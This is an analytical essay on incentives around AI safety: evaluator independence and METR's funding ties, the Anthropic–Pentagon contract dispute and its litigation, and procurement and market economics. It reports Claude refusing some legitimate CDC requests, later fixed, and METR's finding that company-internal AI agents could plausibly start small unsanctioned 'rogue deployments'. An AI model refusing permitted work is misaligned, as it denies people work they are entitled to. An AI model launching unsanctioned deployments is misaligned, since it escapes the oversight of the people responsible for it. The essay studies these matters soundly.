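Ratings shopping became notorious after 2007, when many complex securities with top credit ratings collapsed. In slides for an early version of their work, Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) quoted Tom McGuire, a former head of the rating agency Moody's: "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating." A bank that disliked its rating could adjust the security or try another agency.

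Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, but the inflation appeared much later. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, attribute this to the growing complexity of the securities. In their model, every agency gives an unbiased estimate, and the issuer sees several ratings and discloses the most favorable. Agencies largely agree on simple assets, so issuers gain little by seeking several ratings, but when an asset is complex enough, the ratings differ enough to make shopping worthwhile.

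The earlier example shows how this could happen. Suppose each percentage point on the published score is worth $50,000 to the developer and each assessment costs $100,000. Going from one assessment to two raises the expected best score by 0.56σ. If σ is 1 point, that increase is worth $28,000, so the developer stops at one assessment. If σ is 4 points, it is worth about $113,000, so the developer pays for a second. The developer buys the extra assessment because measurement has become harder, even though it is no greedier or less honest than before.

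AI evaluation seems to be getting noisier too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford, said that broadening an evaluation from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance to the final result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. If they are right, σ is rising, and developers should be more tempted to shop for a favorable evaluator.

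*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) also allows the agencies to be dishonest. Its model has three sources of trouble: agencies may understate risk to attract business, issuers can buy only the most favorable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating wins the fee but risks its reputation, much as in the honesty condition.

In the 2009 version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, even if both follow the same rating policy as the monopolist would, because issuers can shop for a good rating. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a good rating to 20% of bad securities. With one agency, that 20% reaches trusting investors with a good rating. With two agencies whose mistakes are independent, the issuer needs only one of them to be wrong, so the figure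 rises to 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

The second agency does harm only because the issuer can hide its rating. If investors saw both ratings and bought only when both were good, they would buy just 4% of bad securities, although they would also reject more good ones. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before the agency proposes a rating and that every rating be made public. The agency's fee would then no longer depend on whether the issuer liked the rating, and the issuer couldn't publish only the favorable ones. The agency would still have a reason to please the issuer, since it would hope to be hired again.

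Having investors commission the ratings would reduce the bias too, but Skreta and Veldkamp warn that it could collapse the market for information. Buyers might disappear because once one investor has paid for a rating, the others would like to learn it for free. AI evaluations face the same problem, since millions of people would benefit slightly from a good report on a model but almost none would pay for it.

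Bolton and colleagues also predict that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions, because a boom brings more business to win (*g* rises) and fewer failures to expose a bad rating (*d* falls). AI is in a boom. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes developers as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. A damaging report just before a listing could be very expensive for them.

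### Factories in Gujarat and garages in New York

Models show that issuer-pays could cause bias, but not how much. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the western Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

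The sample contained 473 factories. The control group carried on as before. For the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. So auditors wrongly reported at least 52 of every 100 factories as under the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories in that group then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on truthful reports.

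This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits, because random assignment rules out the possibility that the treated factories had better auditors. It's weaker evidence about which part of the arrangement was responsible, because the researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone checked the work, and eventually what earned a bonus. The repeat measurements alone might have had a large effect by raising *d*. The Gujarat experiment therefore can't show on its own that AI developers shouldn't pay their evaluators.

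*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines a market with many more inspectors, using records of 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, where drivers choose the facility that tests their car. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which may explain their leniency.

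The study was not an experiment, and neighborhoods with many garages may differ in other ways from those with few. But the result fits the credit-rating models well and suggests that having many small clients doesn't guarantee honesty. The study covers about 2,500 tests per facility, so one driver is a tiny fraction of a garage's business. Under the honesty condition, a garage should pass a dirty car only if its chance of being caught is below roughly 1 in 2,500, or if getting caught would cost it much less than its whole business. Either is plausible for a busy garage.

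Gujarat's engineers could catch a lenient auditor by measuring the same chimney again and comparing the result with a legal limit. There is no agreed limit for most kinds of dangerous AI behaviour, and two competent teams can disagree about what to measure, so a lenient evaluator might produce the same report as an honest one using different methods.

Even honest evaluators can miss a lot, which makes leniency harder to spot. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved so much material that the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If an investigation like this overlooked something, outsiders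 would find it very hard to tell an innocent mistake from a favor to the developer.

But evaluators of frontier models have more to lose than a garage does. Journalists and rival researchers read their reports closely, and a nonprofit like METR depends on donors who presumably give because they trust it. A large *V* can make up for a small *d*. If METR's reputation were worth $100 million and a developer's goodwill $5 million, a 5% chance of discovery would make the expected loss from a biased report equal to the gain.

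### Access as payment in kind

METR says it takes no money from developers but uses "significant free tokens" from them. It also needs access to unreleased models and internal records for much of its best-known work. A developer that disliked a report could withhold both the tokens and the access. Access therefore belongs in *g*, even when an evaluator refuses money.

If METR's future work depended equally on four developers and on nothing else, each would account for 25% of it, and an honest evaluation of any one of them would be in METR's interest only if dishonesty had more than a 25% chance of being discovered. If half of METR's work used public models and needed nobody's permission, that threshold would fall to 12.5%. So an evaluator that can do useful research without a developer's help has an advantage when it bargains with one.

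METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could leave silently at any point until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR set a relatively high bar for disputing redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

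The option to withdraw silently resembles shopping for an evaluator in that a company that disliked where things were going could leave without readers knowing. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the ones that remain look better than the industry as a whole. METR presumably offered the option because fewer companies would have joined without it.

METR still reached an unflattering conclusion, that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, although they could not have made these very robust. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions despite the concessions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

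METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report supports the same conclusion. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a negative one, and that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it agreed after considering later evidence, including its own tests.

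The review is good evidence that METR will embarrass Anthropic over its reasoning. It's weaker evidence about what METR would do if a great deal of money were at stake, because METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, which left the company free to carry on. A harder test would be a model that METR thought too dangerous to release and Anthropic badly wanted to sell. According to METR's list of updates, it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly since October 2025, so such a test may come, but METR also now has a lot of repeat access to lose.

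### Choosing without paying

In Gujarat, the factories both chose and paid their auditors. AI developers can do one without the other. Experts told Reuters they were worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

Suppose five evaluators work for free and write exactly what they think, but some are more easily alarmed by AI than others. A developer that has read their earlier reports can invite the least alarmed. If their temperaments vary as the errors did in the shopping example, the result will be too favorable by about 1.16 standard deviations, just as if the developer had commissioned five assessments and hidden four. But no reports are hidden in this case, so the disclosure rule that Bolton and colleagues recommend would not reveal the bias.

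A developer can also influence who works on an evaluation and what it covers. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than the one METR had proposed. Even an honest evaluator can report only on what it examines, so a developer can get a better report by steering the evaluator away from a weak point. But a developer may also restrict an evaluation to protect a trade secret.

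Developers do have a reason to choose a harsh evaluator, though. Approval from an evaluator who approves of everything is worthless, so a developer confident in its safety work gains most by convincing a known skeptic. Anthropic's invitation to METR after the critical review in May fits this explanation. The incentive is weakest for developers with something to hide, and those are the ones the public would most like a skeptic to examine.

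### METR's ties to Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he had in mind. Two days later, the writer Kevin Bass posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, in which he claimed that METR depends financially on Anthropic's success and is "on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). According to Bass, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7.7 billion into the Good Ventures Foundation, which supports organizations that fund METR.

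Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claims without verifying them. It cites a Forbes estimate that the donated holding was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which the market valued at $965 billion in May. At that valuation, the holding was worth at most $7.7 billion, which is Bass's minimum figure. The foundation's latest tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name. Moskovitz said the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said the shares did not literally go to his organization, which is legally separate from Good Ventures.

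By Bass's own account, the money would come from a shareholder's foundation, not from Anthropic, so "payroll" is wrong. METR could still have an indirect interest in Anthropic's share price, but that interest may be too small to matter.

If a harsh METR report cut Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose up to $77 million. Suppose the foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year and 2% of its grants eventually reach METR (both figures are invented). METR would then lose about $77,000 a year, compared with the $71 million in commitments it had just raised in six months. On those figures, METR would be foolish to risk its reputation to protect Anthropic's share price. The foundation has far more to lose, so the more realistic worry is that a funder might pressure METR, though nobody seems to have produced evidence that one has.

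The answer changes if METR gets most of its money from this source. METR names many supporters without giving amounts. It does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but its list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds whose donors it does not identify. Publishing the amounts and the pooled funds' donors would do more to settle the argument than anything either side has written.

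In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a better case that relies less on money. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and he thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under such a standard. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

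The last point is correct, but it applies to every evaluator that a company invites in, so replacing METR would not help. The point about friendships is harder to answer, because someone who doesn't care about Anthropic's share price can still hate to write that a friend's work was careless. The Straits Times reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

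METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest. This deals with direct payment quite well, but METR only discloses friendships, and a reader who learns that some staff have friends at AI companies can't tell how much to discount the report. Apollo Research removes people with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of it. METR could do the same for close personal ties, though in such a small field it might lose some of the people who understand the models best.

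The AI researchers' public letter of September 18, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton also signed, set a minimum standard for independence. Evaluators should not be "owned or governed" by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on their findings. METR seems to meet this standard, unless continued access counts as a reward. Apollo seems to meet it too, because it refuses pay that depends on the outcome and the letter does not rule out fixed fees. Faculty's case is more doubtful, because some of Accenture's deployment work may count as business with developers.

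Anthropic's own criterion is stricter in one way, because it says evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Faculty fails the financial part as long as Anthropic pays for its work. Anthropic implicitly concedes this by saying that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR meets the financial part but depends on Anthropic's equipment and permission. Using both is better than using one, because Faculty's staff may have fewer friends at Anthropic and METR doesn't need Anthropic's money. But if both agreed that a model was safe, their biases would not cancel out, because friendship and fees both bias evaluators in Anthropic's favor.

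## Do deployment contracts reward safety or penalise it?

A developer that refuses a customer's terms may lose the contract, just as an evaluator who writes a harsh report may lose access to a developer. Anthropic lost a contract this way in early 2026, when it refused to let the US Department of Defense (which now also calls itself the Department of War) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department then tried to stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all.

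### From a $200 million award to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute and sets out the facts that neither side contested. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always included the two prohibitions.

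The AI office announced awards of the same size to Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer, so the Pentagon had several suppliers from the start. In the autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to all developers by ordering that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

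Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to Judge Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

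Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information published. He had just lost business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. If the Pentagon followed Hegseth's January order, its agreement with OpenAI and any later ones with xAI or Google allow any lawful use. Such a contract can still forbid illegal surveillance, but this adds no restriction for a buyer that has promised to obey the law. A developer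 could limit the buyer more by training its model to refuse some lawful requests.

### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute, a policy group founded by former Trump officials, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold its technology, or attach conditions to it, can endanger an operation without intending sabotage.

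This argument has force. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If every maker of aircraft, satellites and maps attached its own list of forbidden missions, commanders would have to check dozens of contracts before acting. A future developer might also have worse judgment than Anthropic and use the same power to block an operation that nearly everyone supports.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. This arrangement would be more permissive than a flat ban, but it would also give an Anthropic employee a role in decisions during an emergency, which seems to have alarmed Michael more than the bans themselves.

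Anthropic defended its two restrictions on different grounds. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how its product fails. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows practices that existing law was not written to address. Whether the law is good enough is much closer to what elected legislators are supposed to decide, so the government's argument is stronger against the surveillance restriction than against the weapons one.

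Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company that leaves when asked has little power to block a use of its customer's choosing, at least while other developers are willing to do the work.

The Pentagon and Anthropic may not have disagreed about what the military should do. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But his assurance does not cover surveillance that the law permits, which worried Anthropic.

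Michael later described a wider disagreement than the one in Judge Lin's account, where only two restrictions remained in dispute. He told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces parts of the interview. He may have been referring to Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

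### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Early ruling | judge blocked the measures, March 26 | judges let the designation stand for the time being, April 8 |
| Main ruling | for Anthropic, August 27 | for the government, two to one, September 25 |
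| Position in late November | measures blocked | designation in force, Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

In California the government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and the government dropped the argument. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

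On the remaining issue, trust, the memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. It is hard to believe he would have written that if he thought Anthropic was a saboteur.

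Her final order blocks the punitive measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another vendor (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

The Washington case went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, whose judges declined in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. In their order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, they said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in an active war.

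At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude would still be unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". She dissented in September, when the other two judges ruled that Hegseth had "ample support" for his conclusion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

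According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a memo from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory influence it through updates, and did not require evidence of malice. But every developer trains its own models and could supply a bad update. If that is the test, the Pentagon could exclude any developer, and might choose which ones to exclude based on whether they accept its terms.

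Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war.

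### A restriction on use is not a safer model

A developer can reduce the harm its model does by making the model more reliable and secure, or by forbidding customers to use it for certain things. The Pentagon rewarded Anthropic for reliability and security but punished it for restricting how customers could use its model.

Judge Lin noted that before the dispute, the department had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then given it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance allowed Anthropic to support classified projects. Claude also passed the government's most demanding security certification for cloud services that handle unclassified data. A developer with careless security would have struggled to get either the clearance or the certification. The two prohibitions were in force throughout, and nobody at the department called them a security risk.

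The prohibitions were promises by the customer and did not change Claude's behaviour. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

A restriction on use reverses the usual roles in principal-agent theory. The government buying a model is normally the principal, but here the developer is, because it wants the customer to refrain from something and only the customer knows whether it has. Anthropic's prohibitions would have protected Americans from surveillance only if the Pentagon honoured them or someone inside reported a violation. For the same reason, they posed less of a threat to military operations than Hegseth suggested.

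Some safeguards blur the distinction because developers build a restriction into the model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. For example, a safeguard that stops the public from asking about dangerous pathogens might also stop a disease researcher. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit counted past refusals in the government's favor even though Anthropic had resolved them. That could give developers a reason to remove safeguards from government models in advance, including some the buyer would have wanted to keep.

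The weapons restriction also rests on Anthropic's technical judgment that Claude is too unreliable to select targets alone. If that judgment was right, a buyer who insists on that option is asking for permission to misuse the product. A competitor's willingness to grant the permission wouldn't make its model any better at selecting targets.

### How one clause changes who supplies the military

Suppose five developers insist on 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4 restrictions. A buyer that accepts up to two restrictions can choose among four of them. If the buyer accepts none, only the two developers without restrictions remain eligible, and the average number of restrictions among eligible suppliers falls from 0.75 to zero, although no developer has changed its terms. The third developer may then drop its single restriction rather than lose a contract.

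Whether the military ends up with less safe models depends on how else the developers that refuse differ from the others. In an invented example, a department wants a model to plan its logistics, and a serious failure would cost it $1 billion. Developer A is the most careful but won't permit some uses that the department values at $5 million.

| Developer | Price | Chance of a serious failure | Expected cost of failure | Value of forbidden uses | Total cost |
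|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 million | 1% | $10 million | $5 million | $115 million |
| B | $95 million | 2.5% | $25 million | none | $120 million |
| C | $80 million | 5% | $50 million | none | $130 million |

A department that considers everything chooses A. If it insists on a clause allowing any lawful use, A drops out and B wins, so the department pays $5 million more in total and the chance of a serious failure rises from 1% to 2.5%. If it chooses on price alone, C wins with or without the clause, so the unsafe outcome is due to the bidding rule.

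Hegseth could reply that $5 million is far too low. Not counting the forbidden uses, A costs $110 million, so B becomes the better choice if those uses are worth more than $10 million to the department. Much of the argument about elected authority is about who should estimate the value of those uses, and a military at war might reasonably put it very high.

The clause can also make the department safer. If A had the 5% failure rate and C the 1%, excluding A would remove the most dangerous model from the competition. Developers willing to refuse a customer may also be better at building reliable models, since a developer that cares about safety may accept the financial cost of both. But the Pentagon dispute isn't evidence of this, because the government agreed that Claude was neither more nor less dangerous than its competitors' models.

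So far the department bears the whole cost of a failure. If half of that cost falls on people outside the department, and the department ignores that half, the totals become $110 million for A, $107.5 million for B and $105 million for C. The department then chooses C, the least safe model, even though it has calculated its own costs correctly.

Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year. The designation made refusing far more expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue if they took full effect, and $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against the figure. A smaller developer would have to care a great deal about a restriction to risk losing 20 times a contract's yearly value.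 Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared the same treatment, so the case may have influenced negotiations that the public will never hear about.

### Quality that nobody can write into a contract

A contract can ban surveillance in one sentence, even if lawyers may dispute what it covers. A clause requiring a model to be careful is much harder to write, because the parties would have to agree on what carefulness means and prove to a court that it was missing. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses what happens when a government hires a private company for work whose quality the contract can't fully specify. Its main example is prisons, where an operator can save money by hiring cheaper, less capable guards without breaching its contract.

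Suppose an AI developer could save $4 million by skipping a last round of testing, but skipping it would raise the customer's expected losses by $9 million. If the contract doesn't mention that round, the developer skips it and keeps the savings, and the two parties together are $5 million worse off.

The developer could also spend $3 million on a better way of catching errors, which would be worth $5 million to the customer. It can demand extra payment for the improvement, but only after it has spent the money. If the developer and customer split the benefit equally, the developer gets $2.5 million and loses $500,000. So it improves quality too little, as well as cutting costs too much.

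Government employees would have a weaker incentive to cut costs, because they couldn't keep the savings. They would also have little reason to improve quality, since the government could adopt their ideas and replace them. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favor public provision where cost-cutting would seriously damage quality and improvements matter less. Improvements matter a great deal in AI, and few governments could build a leading model themselves, so their argument is more useful for understanding what can go wrong with AI contracts than for justifying state-owned models.

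Testing can reveal some of this hidden quality, so that a contract can depend on it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests. But tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰).

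Competition on price can lower quality when buyers can't observe it. In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms* (1995), Manelli and Vincent studied purchases in which only the sellers know the quality of their goods. Better products usually cost more to make, so the seller who can bid lowest tends to have the worst product.

In a simple example, two developers are each equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer's model costs it $90 million and is worth $130 million to the buyer. A careless developer's model costs it $60 million and is worth $70 million to the buyer. The buyer holds an auction and pays the lower bidder what the other developer bid, so it makes sense for each to bid its true cost.

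- If both are careful, which happens a quarter of the time, the buyer pays $90 million and gains $40 million.
- If one of them is careless, which happens half the time, the careless one wins, and the buyer pays $90 million for a model worth $70 million.
- If both are careless, the buyer pays $60 million and gains $10 million.

The buyer gains an average of $2.5 million from the auction. It would gain an average of $10 million by picking a developer at random and offering it $90 million, because both kinds of developer would accept and the model would be worth $100 million on average. The auction does worse because a careless developer wins it 75% of the time, whereas random choice picks one only half the time.

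Manelli and Vincent don't conclude that auctions are always bad. If careful work added more to a model's cost than to its value, the buyer would be right to want the cheaper model. Price seems to have had nothing to do with the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, so the theory applies better to a company comparing similar chatbots by price per token, especially if nobody there has time to test them properly.

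### What do companies and consumers pay for?

If businesses pay more for safe models, Anthropic's reputation might help it earn back what it lost at the Pentagon. The analyst Mandeep Singh thought this reputation had already helped sales, but sales alone can't confirm that, because a company may choose Claude because it wants a secure supplier or because it likes how Claude writes code. A good test would be whether customers choosing between models of similar ability and price pick the one with the better security record.

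The court record shows how business customers reacted to the government's measures. More than 100 of them contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", according to Judge Lin's order. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, although that agency has nothing to do with weapons. Defense contractors began looking for ways to stop relying on Anthropic.

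These customers wanted a supplier that would still be available next year, and Anthropic's refusal had made it less reliable in that sense. None of them seems to have complained that Claude was unsafe. The Pentagon's preferences thus affected companies that had no view about autonomous weapons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in November that federal contractors using Anthropic's models still risked breaching their contracts or losing the service, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

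Government demand for Claude's abilities continued despite the dispute. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and offered it for defensive work. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it within weeks, while another part of the government was defending the designation in court. A developer whose model is hard to replace can apparently refuse more than its competitors can without losing government users.

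The designation didn't scare off investors either, who evidently expected Anthropic to survive it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19, over 400 times the most it could have earned from the Pentagon award, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera. The shares closed 17% above the offer price and lost much of that gain before trading opened the next day, around the time of Michael's interview. New shares often swing like this, so the interview may not have caused the drop. Investors may have been betting on Anthropic's coding products, so the listing is not evidence that markets reward restraint.

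Consumer subscriptions could in principle replace the revenue from a lost contract. Assuming each subscriber pays $20 a month, about 417,000 new subscribers would replace $100 million a year from the Pentagon, which is a plausible number for a popular app. Replacing $2 billion a year would take more than eight million. A two-year contract is also steadier, because consumers who switch over a news story may switch again when another company releases a better model.

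Staff at competing developers supported Anthropic in court. In California, 38 people who work on AI, many of them presumably at companies that would gain from Anthropic's exclusion, argued that the measures would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Signing a brief is a much smaller step than resigning, so this support is weak evidence about whether a developer that accepts any lawful use will lose safety researchers to one that refuses.

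### When customers compete on safety

A company that builds a product on someone else's model has its own reasons to want the model to be safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks whether those reasons are strong enough. His example is competing travel agencies that use the same language model to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, while the developer loses nothing directly.

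In the model, the developer first decides how much safety training to pay for, and each agency then negotiates its fee. After that, each agency can pay for further training with its own data, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *N* is the total amount of useful safety training, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive imperfect training is, and β measures how quickly more training helps. The developer's training benefits every agency but suits each of them less well than the agency's own.

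Each agency keeps adding training until another unit costs as much as it brings in. If λ is the price of a unit of training and *A* is the profit an agency gains when its cost falls slightly, it stops at

*N* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

*A* is larger for one agency acting alone than for the whole industry, because an agency with lower costs takes some customers from its competitors. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. With *m* agencies, whose services resemble one another to a degree γ between 0 and 1, Tsoy's formulas make *A* larger by a factor of

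(2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ).

With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2.33. If β is 1, *N* grows with the square root of *A*, so competing agencies have about 53% more safety training than if they had agreed on the most profitable amount, and accidents cost about a third less per sale.

This is too much only from the agencies' point of view. When Tsoy's measure includes the benefit to their customers from the market itself, the best amount in this example is about 3.5% above what competition produces. That measure still leaves out any harm accidents do to customers, so the real shortfall could be larger. *N* can also fall as the number of agencies rises, because each agency earns less in a crowded market and so has less reason to spend on training.

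The developer's safety training helps all five agencies, but the developer negotiates with each one separately and recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose each agency pays a flat subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, the agencies still add some training of their own, and the developer's training transfers to them at the square root of its amount. The developer then provides only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. All five agencies would gain if they jointly paid for more, but each would prefer the others to pay. Tsoy finds that charging by the token makes the shortfall worse, because higher fees then lead agencies to use the model less.

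The result depends on there being a single developer. Real customers can threaten to switch, which might push developers to spend more on safety, or to cut prices and spend less on it. Tsoy also assumes that the AI model doesn't let one agency drive the others out of business, and he deliberately excludes catastrophic risks. An agency whose chatbot misleads a traveller soon hears about it and pays for the mistake. If the same AI model helped someone build a biological weapon, the agency and its competitors would suffer at most a tiny part of the harm, so they have little reason to pay the developer to prevent it.

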